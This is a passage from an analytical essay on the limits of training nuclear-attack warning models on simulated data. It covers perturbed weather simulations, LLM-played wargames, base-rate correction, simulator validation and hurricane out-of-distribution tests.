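Hakim and Agrawal's main example is Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and struck Nova Scotia. Ten years earlier, Hurricane Sandy had made a westward turn unique in the record and hit the east coast of the United States. They looked for a small change in the weather that would have turned Fiona west in the same way two days later.

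They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines equations for the motion of the air with corrections learned from past weather. They gave each forecast a loss, a number that falls as the forecast gets closer to what they wanted. In simplified notation it is

J = (h − g)² + aC + bN.

Here h is the forecast height of a certain pressure level above a point near Sandy's landfall, and g is the target, a very low height that corresponds to an intense storm. C measures how far the starting temperatures depart from the recorded ones. N measures how abruptly the simulated atmosphere changes in its first hour, and penalizing it discourages noisy solutions. The weights a and b set how much each penalty counts.

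The computer runs the forecast and calculates J. It then works backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each starting value would affect J. It shifts all the values slightly in the direction that lowers J and runs the forecast again. Hakim and Agrawal repeated this procedure, called gradient descent, 1,000 times. Over the first 200 rounds, the simulated storm moved from Nova Scotia to the American coast, and over the remaining 800 it grew stronger.

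The final storm had a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Sandy. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, especially to a nearby trough in the jet stream that then merged with the hurricane. The same settings turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into storms of 922 to 936 hectopascals at the same spot.

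The label on such a case comes from a weather model, and the researchers chose the outcome in advance. The storm's severity depends on the weight a, which they describe as arbitrary. Multiplying a by five weakens the storm to 940 hectopascals, about the same as Sandy, and setting it to zero gives 896. They ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes to the starting temperatures, and none produced a storm close to the gray swan. That suggests the storm was unlikely, but they give no probability for it, so adding such storms to a training set provides examples but no base rate.

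The grid was also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. For most of the two days, the unaltered forecast put Fiona's pressure at 984 to 990 hectopascals, while the real storm's was 930 to 935. Finer versions of NeuralGCM still produced a storm stronger than Sandy from the altered starting conditions. Hakim and Agrawal leave the harder test, in a conventional high-resolution model, to later work.

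This method relies on equations that describe the motion of air well enough that a slightly different start leads to a storm that could physically happen. Nobody has equations like that for a nuclear crisis. A developer could ask a language model to rewrite the Soviet false alarm of 1983 so that it ends in a launch, but the model's changes would come from the writing about nuclear war in its training data.

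### What a model learns from simulated crises

The model estimates the probability of attack in each simulated crisis from visible signs, such as troop movements and radio traffic. Training then adjusts the model to improve its average score. Suppose 1,000 simulated crises show the same signs and 300 of them end in attack. The model gets its best Brier score on these cases by answering 30%. With enough games and a flexible enough model, its answer for any pattern of signs approaches how often that pattern ends in attack in the simulator.

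That frequency depends on the simulator's rules, which imply a theory of deterrence even if the designers never wrote one down. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other officers, in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the designers' instructions gave weights to Russian institutions and penalised escalation according to the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The simulated Russia kept up the pressure but never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia who reviewed the game found ChatGPT's version more measured than the Kremlin, which uses nuclear rhetoric and sometimes reacts disproportionately.

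Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty and partly to the model's training on written theory. If a developer trained a warning model on thousands of games like this one, the training data would contain no Russian nuclear threats, and the first real one would be unlike anything the model was trained on. The simulated Russia also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. A human gamemaster was checking each move for obvious errors, which would be difficult across thousands of games.

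A change in the design can also push the labels the other way. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times, so the results are weak evidence about AI players in general. But they do show that a single instruction can change the labels in a dataset, and a developer who downloads the finished games may never see that instruction.

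### Why fresh games cannot expose a wrong rule

In *NWP-Based Deep Learning for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Prediction*, Kieu, Luong and Nguyen (2025) ran a weather simulator ten times, for ten simulated days each, and saved its state every ten minutes, which gave them 14,400 training cases. They calculated the labels, such as maximum wind speed, directly from the simulator's output. Developers normally test a model on cases it has not seen. Because neighbouring moments of one storm look alike, Kieu and colleagues set aside a whole run for testing instead of picking moments at random.

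This protects against memorisation. It can't reveal a mistake in the simulator, because the same program produced the test run and its labels.

In a hypothetical simulator, a government attacks whenever it has more than twice as many missiles as its opponent. A developer trains a model on 100,000 games from this simulator, and the model is right in 99% of 10,000 new ones. If real governments are most likely to attack when they are weak and afraid of losing their missiles, the simulator's rule is backwards. The model would still score 99%, because the simulator would produce the same games and labels.

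The expected test score is the average of score(f(x), y), where f is the model and the signs x and outcome y come from the simulator. That average doesn't include the real relation between signs and attacks, so no fact about real attacks can change it. More games only make the average more precise. League and Dawson likewise point out that, in games between language models, a thousand runs measure one model precisely but don't remove its bias, and that finding the bias requires comparing the model with something outside it.

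The same problem can arise even when the simulator is mostly physics. *GURU* (2026) describes a classifier for satellite manoeuvres trained entirely on 200,396 simulated records. The classifier scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on measures of missed and mistaken detections. The manoeuvre types separate cleanly in a plot of the simulated data, which the paper takes as confirmation that the data capture real differences and not artefacts of the simulation. But an artefact that differed between types would separate them just as cleanly. The simulator may well be right, because orbital mechanics is well understood from centuries of observing real orbits, but there are no comparable observations of decisions to start a nuclear war.

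### Too many attacks

Wargames usually begin when a crisis is already under way. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes one of the college's games, in which the first day covers a six-month crisis and the second brings a Chinese invasion and the American response. This makes sense for teaching officers to plan a campaign, but a model trained on such games would learn that every crisis leads to war. League and Dawson add that games give players a strong bias towards action, since people who travel to a two-week exercise rarely want to leave things as they are.

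Even ordinary wars are rare in the real world. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, counted each pair of countries once for every year since the Second World War, which gave 303,814 cases. The two countries were at war in 1,042 of them, or 0.34%.

Developers often deliberately make attacks more common in training data than in reality. King and Zeng recommend collecting every war and only a small sample of peaceful cases, rarely more than two to five times as many, because each extra peaceful case adds little information. This is sound if the researcher corrects the probabilities afterwards. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that medical models trained on rebalanced data without such a correction strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome. The overestimation was worse for rarer outcomes, and the models were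 no better at ranking patients by risk.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the standard correction. Let p be the model's probability, t the share of attacks in the training data and b the true base rate. Then

corrected probability = pr / (pr + (1 − p)s), where r = b/t and s = (1 − b)/(1 − t).

Suppose half the training cases are attacks and the model reports 99%. If the true base rate is 1 in 1,000, then r = 0.002 and s = 1.998, and the corrected probability is

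0.99 × 0.002 / (0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 1.998) = 0.00198 / 0.02196 ≈ 9%.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A report of 99% from evenly balanced data means that the signs are 99 times as common before an attack as otherwise. Multiplying the real starting odds of 1 to 999 by 99 gives 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. The same report leads to very different conclusions at other base rates:

| True base rate, per case | What a report of 99% becomes |
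|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

The correction therefore needs the base rate of first strikes, which nobody knows. King and Zeng could calculate the base rate for wars because historians have listed the wars and anyone can count pairs of countries, but there have been no first strikes to count. In related work, they handled an unknown base rate by using a range of possible values to calculate a range of probabilities. Here, a base rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 would turn the model's 99% into anything from 0.1% to 9%, which may be too wide a range to guide a decision.

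The base rate also has to be for the same kind of case that the model judges. If the model judges dangerous crises, Laplace's rule gives a base rate of 20% per crisis, and the corrected figure would be 96%. If the model issues a report every fortnight, the rule's 1.3% a year is about 1 in 2,000 per fortnight, and the corrected figure would be 5%.

Small differences between high probabilities matter too. When corrected for a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a reported probability of 99% drops to 9%, while one of 99.9% drops to 50%. A developer can run enough simulated games to tell 99% from 99.9%, but only for the attacks that the simulator generates.

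Even with the right base rate, the formula works only if attacks and non-attacks each show the same signs in training as in use, so that only their proportions differ. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) states this condition and traces the formula to a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, who derived it from Bayes' rule. Simulated attacks could easily violate this condition if, as Shapkin warned the East Germans, a real attack does not set off every indicator.

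Suppose that one such sign appears before 99% of simulated attacks and in 1% of simulated crises without an attack, but before only half of real attacks. When the sign is present, the model's estimate is 99%, which falls to 9% after correction for a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The right answer is 5%. The error is larger when the sign is missing. The corrected estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, while the true chance is about 1 in 2,000, or 50 times as high, so the model would falsely reassure its users.

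### Oversampling, mixed simulators and near-misses

A common remedy for a shortage of attack examples is to create more from the few available. The best-known method, SMOTE, takes two similar cases from the rare class and creates a new one somewhere between them. Liu tested it on five public datasets with two kinds of model, both made of many decision trees. SMOTE slightly increased the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.052 to 0.061, but also slightly improved the models' ability to rank cases.

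Throwing away common cases until the classes were balanced did much more damage, raising the average gap to 0.186. In a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Much of that increase came from having only about 50 cases left to train on.

The prior-correction formula did not fix the SMOTE models. For one of the two kinds, the gap grew from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu hypothesizes that creating cases between real ones changes the typical signs of the rare class, which breaks the formula's assumption. If this is right, the formula should also fail wherever developers invent the rare cases. Recalibration did work, reducing the gap to about 0.02. It compares the model's probabilities with outcomes in real cases kept out of training and adjusts them to fit.

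Neither SMOTE nor recalibration can be used in its normal form, because there are no real first strikes to draw on. SMOTE creates new examples by blending existing ones, and blending simulated attacks only produces more attacks like the simulator's. Recalibration needs some real attacks in the held-out data.

A model trained on several simulators, or several versions of one, is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one. Kieu and colleagues ran their simulator with different treatments of clouds, radiation and turbulence because no single treatment represents all tropical cyclones well. For wargames, League and Dawson propose varying the language model, its maker and its instructions to find out how much each affects the results. If the frequency of attacks depends heavily on which company's model plays the president, the label is unreliable.

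Agreement among simulators is less informative, since they may share a mistake. Language models from different companies, for example, were trained on many of the same books on deterrence. A developer who combines simulators must also decide how much weight to give each one. If three simulators estimate the chance of attack in the same crisis at 2%, 20% and 60%, equal weights give 27%, while giving the first half the weight and the others a quarter each gives 21%. The developer can't use past attacks to check which weighting is better.

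Near-misses add real events to the training data. They are crises and false alarms that went far towards disaster and then stopped, such as the Cuban missile crisis or the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983. King and Zeng explain the value of such cases with a medical example. Suppose a researcher compares liver cancer patients from a hospital with healthy people from the whole population. The patients differ in having cancer, but also in having sought care and found the right specialist. A better comparison group is people who took the same test and turned out not to have the disease. Similarly, a warning model can learn from near-misses what a frightening situation without an attack looks like, which it can't learn from quiet weeks.

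As with the tested patients, the results then apply only to situations that get that far. Every near-miss also has the label "no attack". Labeling the Cuban missile crisis as one-third of an attack, based on Kennedy's lower estimate of the odds of war, would record his opinion and not an outcome.

If every attack in the training set is simulated and every non-attack is a real near-miss, the model can score perfectly by learning to recognise simulated data. With infrared scenes like those from FLUX, it might only need to detect unusual smoothness, and it would then miss a real attack because it lacked that smoothness. The developer can avoid this by simulating near-misses with the same program that makes the attacks, and can then use the real near-misses to check the simulated ones.

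### Who is generating wargame data

The US Air Force's WarMatrix is the best-documented current programme. Military Times' *US Air Force wants AI to power high speed wargaming* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Air Force asked industry for simulations up to 10,000 times faster than real time, with every entity "represented as an autonomous agent". The Air Force first used WarMatrix operationally in a two-week game that had more than 150 participants and ended on 27 March 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) says the game produced a "robust dataset" for later analysis, but does not mention training a model on it.

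WarMatrix logs events and uses AFSIM, a physics-based combat simulator, to settle engagements. The U.S. Air Force briefing also lists reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and includes "User vs AI" in the development plan. A program that learned by playing inside WarMatrix would learn AFSIM's rules, which may be good for deciding whether a missile reaches its target but provide no evidence about whether a president would launch one.

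APL announced a similar effort, GenWar Lab, in October 2025. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2025), one of its tools lets people play with and against AI versions of advisers and enemy leaders, and could run hundreds of games in days so that analysts can look for patterns. Another tool connects players to AFSIM. APL, too, presents the results as material for analysts and does not mention training a warning model.

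Breaking Defense (2025) reports that parts of the US defence and energy departments and the intelligence community have asked APL to adapt GenWar and SAGE to classified networks and secret data about adversaries. Secret data could correct errors such as the Polish gas deal, but are less likely to show how a foreign leader would behave in a nuclear crisis that has never happened. Kevin Mather, who leads GenWar Lab, told SIGNAL Media that his colleagues were studying how well language models can play wargames. He said "the much harder question" was how well the models replicate an adversary.

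## Checking a simulator when the event cannot be observed

Engineers check a simulator in three ways. Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended. Validation means checking whether that design matches the world well enough for a stated use. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off the answer could be, given the unknowns in the inputs and the rules.

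In the hypothetical simulator, a government attacks once it has more than twice as many missiles as its opponent. Verification would catch a programming error such as typing that comparison backwards. A tester would give one side 300 missiles and the other 100, then check whether the stronger side attacks. To quantify uncertainty, the tester could replace "twice" with values from 1.5 to 4 and record how much the share of runs that end in an attack changes. Only validation can help establish whether real governments attack at any such ratio, and nobody can validate a simulated first strike by comparing it with a real one.

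### What a developer can still check

A developer can validate parts of the simulator with data from test launches and exercises, such as a missile's flight time, a radar's error rate and the minutes it takes to get a president on the line. But no one can measure how a president would respond to a convincing warning of attack. Validating each part separately also doesn't validate the whole simulator, because it can miss ways that parts fail together. At Fukushima, a single tsunami wave disabled the generators together.

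Developers can also run the simulator on past crises that stopped short of nuclear war. If there were ten such crises, a simulator with a 30% chance of producing a nuclear strike in each would have less than a 3% chance of matching the record of no strikes, so this check can expose a simulator that is much too violent. But a simulator with a 5% strike rate would match the record 60% of the time, so the check does little to distinguish it from one in which nobody ever attacks. Developers can learn more by checking intermediate steps, such as whether the simulated Kennedy chooses a blockade over an air strike, but no crisis has reached the steps they most need to check.

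Language models are harder to check because their training data includes the history. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model like that would reproduce the Cuban missile crisis accurately, but this would not show that it can simulate a crisis that has never happened. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) warns that models can often infer which event a disguised scenario describes, so removing the names and dates may not help. League and Dawson propose starting from the exact historical record and changing it step by step to find the point at which the model stops repeating what actually happened.

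If two independently built simulators give a 2% and a 60% chance of attack for the same crisis, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right, since they may share a mistake.

Varying the assumptions shows which ones most affect the estimated risk. Suppose the yearly number of serious false alarms is uncertain by a factor of two, and the chance that leaders launch after one is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. The simulated risk then covers a 200-fold range. The assumption about leaders accounts for a factor of 100, so better radar data would barely narrow the range. But this method only tests assumptions that someone has thought to include.

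Finally, developers can ask experts to tell real cases from simulated ones. An expert might read 20 pairs of crisis records and pick out the real one in each pair. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 suggests that the simulated records differ detectably from the real ones. A score of 10 shows only that this expert couldn't tell them apart. The records have to stop before any nuclear attack, because there is no real attack to put in the pair. Experts can still judge whether a simulated attack looks plausible, as the Russia specialists did for the Svalbard game, but those judgements depend on the same theories that the simulator is supposed to test.

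### Certifying a warhead without exploding it

American weapons laboratories face a problem that looks similar. The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in September 1992, but the laboratories' directors must assess each year whether the warheads would still work. They rely on computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties.

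In a typical warhead, chemical explosives compress a plutonium core, which starts a chain reaction. A small amount of fusion fuel boosts this first explosion, and the energy sets off a larger second stage. If the first explosion is too weak, the second stage fails. So the laboratories estimate the first stage's yield, Y, and the lowest yield that would still set off the second, Y_min. The margin is

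M = Y − Y_min.

They then divide M by U, the combined uncertainty in both estimates. A ratio well above 1 means the warhead should work even if the estimates are off by as much as the analysts think possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Y is 10 units and Y_min is 7, each uncertain by 1 unit. The margin is 3 and the total uncertainty U is 2, so the ratio is 1.5. If ageing lowers Y to 8.5, the ratio falls to 0.75, which means the uncertainty exceeds the margin. The laboratory can raise the margin, for example by replacing the fusion fuel's tritium, which has a half-life of about 12 years, or it can run experiments that reduce the uncertainty. Halving U to 1 would bring the ratio back to 1.5.

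This is only as reliable as the estimate of U. The laboratories can estimate U because they have the results of 1,054 American nuclear tests, and their programs must reproduce old tests before anyone trusts them on an ageing warhead. They can also rely on plutonium following the same physical laws in every warhead and every decade, so an experiment on a small sample today is evidence about the whole stockpile. Most of their work is judging small departures from designs that once exploded as intended.

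Even with those advantages, certification without testing has failed at least once. During the 1958 to 1961 halt in testing, American designers changed the chemical explosive in the W52, a warhead for a short-range missile. According to a 1983 report by the weapons physicist Jack Rosengren, a 1963 test of the warhead produced only a small fraction of the expected yield. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, later argued that such failures came from designs that nobody had tested thoroughly. Today's laboratories have far better computers and data from many more past tests, and Kidder's argument would make that data even more important.

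A simulator of leaders' decisions has no equivalent of the 1,054 nuclear tests to reproduce. League and Dawson note that there are no data on decisions at the top of the escalation ladder. Leaders also do not obey fixed laws, like those of physics, that would let an experiment on one carry over to another. The public evidence about them is deliberately skewed too. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed.

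People can calculate a margin without knowing its uncertainty, as the KGB's 100-point scale shows. In 1984 Soviet power stood at 45, 5 points above the danger mark of 40. Nobody could say whether the uncertainty was 1 point or 50, because no attack had ever shown where the real threshold was, or whether there was one.

### Human players as evidence

Wargames at least have real people make the decisions. Panda and Reddie value them mainly for showing how and why players reach a decision, such as which intelligence they discount or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. After the game, players can explain their reasoning, which a missile count can't show.

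*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines declassified records of 26 political-military games that American policymakers and officers played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not their opponents had them. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't fully explain restraint against opponents without nuclear weapons, so the games are some evidence that other considerations, such as reputation or doubts about military usefulness, also hold people back. They are better evidence about Americans than about anyone else, since Americans usually played the enemy too. They also amount to fewer than 26 independent observations, because players and designers overlapped between games.

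Records of old games don't show what would have happened if one feature had been different. Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the Unthinkable*, used experiments to test the effect of such a change. In their game, SIGNAL, three players each run an invented country, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the arsenals to compare play with and without lower-yield nuclear weapons, and ran a survey experiment alongside the game. People could play SIGNAL online, so the researchers could collect far more games than a traditional exercise allows.

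These experiments need many games. Suppose players used nuclear weapons in 30% of games with low-yield weapons and 20% of games without them. An experimenter would need about 290 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the experimenter assigned arsenals at random, the ten-point gap would be good evidence that low-yield weapons affected these players' choices. The 30% rate would be almost no help in estimating how often governments would use nuclear weapons, because it depends on the scoring rules and on who played.

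*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach with 580 players in a crisis game. Teams that could hack into the enemy's nuclear command network tended to do so. Such an attack is closer to a first strike than most wargame results are, because disabling an opponent's command system is one way to disarm it.

Nobody dies in a wargame, so players may choose differently from real leaders. Economics experiments suggest that stakes can matter a great deal. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. With small sums, people often refuse unfair offers out of anger. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in north-eastern India with sums worth up to about 1,600 hours of local pay. At the highest stakes, refusals almost disappeared.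 People who refuse give up money to retaliate, so by analogy wargames might overstate how readily leaders would retaliate.

The lack of real stakes could bias the games in either direction. It may make players bolder, but a player who knows that her family is safe also won't feel much fear of being hit first, and that fear may lead to a first strike. League and Dawson's point that games push players towards action makes the restraint that Pauly found more persuasive, but it doesn't show how frightened leaders would behave.

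Historical evidence suggests that players feel some real reluctance to use nuclear weapons, even in a game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites work by John Emery on early American efforts to replace human players with computer models. The computers played more "rationally" and used nuclear weapons more often. The usual explanation is that they lacked moral values and empathy, though the programs' other assumptions could also have produced the difference.

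### Language models in the players' seats

Unlike those early programs, language models learned from human writing, so they might have absorbed some of that reluctance. Lamparth and colleagues tested how closely the models imitate human players. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then chose a response after learning that it had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played separate games. In each game, one model wrote the discussion for a whole team of six.

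The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. So the more capable models were less like the experts by this measure. In an earlier version of the study by Lamparth and colleagues, with 107 experts in 21 teams, the counts were 13 for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4.

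With 48 human games and 80 simulated ones, a model could differ from the experts by 15 percentage points on a common action and still often count as a match. Finding no detectable difference is a reasonable way to screen models, but a developer who wants to use them as substitutes needs evidence that any difference is small.

Some other results are more troubling. The models made much the same choices whether the researchers described every player on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. A simulator built on such models would miss differences between leaders. Those differences may account for most of the risk if nervous governments are far more likely to launch than calm ones, as in the invented fault tree. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when told to argue, which the researchers call "farcical harmony".

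The president's instructions told players to protect American lives first, then the ships, and to avoid escalation. Adding these instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Longer simulated discussions also made the models more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it. All the models also chose more actions in total in longer discussions, which took them further from the human average. A developer who adjusted the discussion length to match human aggression could therefore make the total number of actions less realistic.

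These models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to produce less farcical discussions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes that the game had no nuclear options, so the comparison also can't validate a simulated first strike. Tests that give current models nuclear options show what they tend to choose, but there are no real decisions to compare those choices with.

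### Too little variety

A model that matches the average person can still be useless for rare events. Wu and colleagues argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona" and vary less than real people. In a number-guessing game they discuss, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers, 33, 50 and 66, but gave the numbers in between much less often. They also reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate people. Fewer than half explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied, and most of those found less variety than in human populations.

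A simulator can pass any test of its average and still greatly understate the chance of a rare event. Suppose, as an invented example, that leaders' willingness to attack follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and only those above 95 would order a first strike. That's about 1 leader in 740. If the simulated leaders have the same average but a standard deviation of 10, only about 1 in 290,000 would. The simulator would understate the danger by a factor of roughly 400.

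Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report variety as well as averages, and make only qualitative claims about groups when variety is too low. For a nuclear simulator, this would rule out treating the share of games that end in attack as a probability.

### Conditions for trusting simulated societies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets out six conditions for using language models to study human groups, and checks 576 simulations from 350 papers against these conditions.

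| Condition | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what others actually do | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't dictate the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with real human data | 36.1% |

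The percentages leave out studies that didn't report enough to judge. Only 14 of the 576 met all six conditions. When the researchers repeated five well-known experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often vanished or reversed.

Six recent models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% in a smaller pilot with older models. The two sets of studies differ, but the result is consistent with the researchers' view that more capable models make this problem worse. Results were especially poor for strategic games, only 17.3% of which met the unawareness condition. A model that recognises a test of deterrence theory may act out the theory, in which case its behaviour would not be evidence that leaders follow it.

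A simulated first strike could meet the first five conditions with enough care. It can't fully meet the sixth, because there are no human data on the event. Developers could compare the earlier stages of a simulated crisis with those of real crises, but this would justify claims only about those stages.

People who use simulators also seem to care whether they can check them. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes about 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. The researchers built a simulation of a graduation ceremony that eventually had 13,000 agents, who moved around, received announcements and talked to one another. The preparedness team engaged seriously only when it could check the parts it cared about against reality. It then used the simulations to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures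 and the layout of the site, not to forecast what would happen in an emergency.

A university holds a graduation ceremony every year, so staff can compare a simulated crowd with a real one, even if they have never had to evacuate it. If the two match, some trust in the simulated evacuation is reasonable, because the same people would be using the same exits. Routine diplomacy is a much poorer guide to a nuclear crisis, because leaders who believe that missiles are on the way may behave very differently. A simulator's good record on ordinary crises could still persuade officials to rely on it in a nuclear crisis, where nobody has checked it.

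Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that developers can't validate simulations of events that never happen by measuring predictive accuracy, as they would with an ordinary machine-learning model. They propose three preconditions. First, the people being simulated should help design and check the model. Second, officials shouldn't treat the simulated behaviour of marginalised groups as a neutral finding. Third, to ensure accountability, a named person should be responsible for every important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation.

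For nuclear simulators, independent validation is the most useful of these demands. The KGB designed RYAN, ran it and told political leaders what its results meant, so nobody outside the service was well placed to challenge its assumptions. Participation is harder to arrange, since a rival government won't help build a model of its own leaders. Retired officials from that country might help, and could at least spot errors like the Polish gas deal. Luo and colleagues also warn that a provisional result can gain authority once it enters the official record, and may then become a baseline for later models. An independent reviewer would need to trace a figure back to its source before counting it as evidence.

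### Safety cases, and games that explore

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases suit wargames well because the same game might be safe for training junior staff but unsafe for advising a president.

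Matlin identifies five failure modes. In a nuclear game, they might look like this:

- Decision laundering: officials present a choice they had already made as the finding of a neutral simulation.
- Adjudication opacity: the model acting as umpire rules that half the missiles survived, and nobody can find out why.
- Role collapse: the model playing a hostile general starts to sound like a helpful assistant.
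- Escalation through adjudication: the umpire interprets an ambiguous naval manoeuvre as an attack, so its ruling, and no player's order, starts the war.
- Failure of strategic imagination: no player tries anything that isn't already in the literature.

Two of the five concern the umpire, which comparisons between human and simulated players don't test. Lamparth and colleagues gave every team the same second move, whatever the team had done in the first, so no umpire could affect the results. In an open-ended game, the umpire could distort the outcome even if human experts replaced every model player.

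Matlin thinks that neither ordinary benchmarks nor the game itself can establish that such a game is safe to rely on. For now, it should be used to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. If an agent recommends a strike in a simulated crisis, that is a reason to keep it away from real ones, even if the simulated crisis is unrealistic. But an agent that behaves well in a thousand games may still fail in a situation that none of them contained. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 100 studies, was less cautious. It offered recommendations for deploying AI in open-ended wargames and argued that AI was fast approaching expert ability at strategic planning. Greater ability wouldn't answer the later objections, because an AI could be excellent at strategy and still imitate a particular president poorly.

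Panda and Reddie would mostly avoid using language models as players. They suggest using them to write scenarios, look for inconsistencies before a game begins, and search hundreds of pages of notes for places where players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. They argue that games between models provide data about models, not people. League and Dawson agree but consider models worth studying in their own right, because leaders may soon take advice from them. Both views are compatible with using such games to explore possibilities. For that, a game only needs to produce a sequence of events that experts, checking each step, agree could happen. Prediction requires much more, because the developer must show that attacks happen in the game about as often as they would in the world.

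Fault trees give zero probability to any path that the analyst forgot. A language model could help by simulating thousands of crises and listing every route to a launch that occurs in them. Specialists could then discard the impossible routes and add the rest to the tree. How often a route appeared in the simulations shouldn't affect the probability they give it. The model may also miss some routes, so finding no new ones is poor evidence that none exist.

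## Withholding known events to test a model on the unseen

To see how a model performs on an unfamiliar kind of event, developers can remove a known kind from its training data and then test the model on it. Weather researchers have tried this with hurricanes, for which they can compare thousands of forecasts with what the storms did.

### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a kind of event with enough recorded cases to test on, and set a measurable line that defines it.
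2. Remove every case beyond that line from the training data, along with close relatives that would give the model much the same information.
3. Train a control model of the same design on data that has lost equally many cases at random but still contains the extremes.
4. Test both models on real extremes from outside the training period.

Researchers include the control because a model may do badly simply from having less data. They also repeat each training run several times, since training starts from random settings and two runs can produce different models.

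Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead and builds longer forecasts from those short steps. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015. They removed from one copy of the data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This eliminated roughly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest, and a quarter of the training data.

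The control left out a random quarter of the training data but kept all the strong storms. Two other versions left out strong storms from only one region, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, and a fifth used all the data. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times and tested the resulting 25 models on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

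One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in one day in 2023. The team made 255 forecasts of Lee with each version, running each of its five models from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Nearly all the forecasts from the full-data version and the control reached Category 5, though about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then recovered slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. A forecaster relying on that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

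The pattern held across all 20 storms, even when the forecast began after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hectopascals. Given a storm stronger than any in its training data, the model weakened it towards the range it had learned. A few forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The version trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of the Category 5 storms. A developer who checked only the usual accuracy scores would have missed this failure and approved the model.

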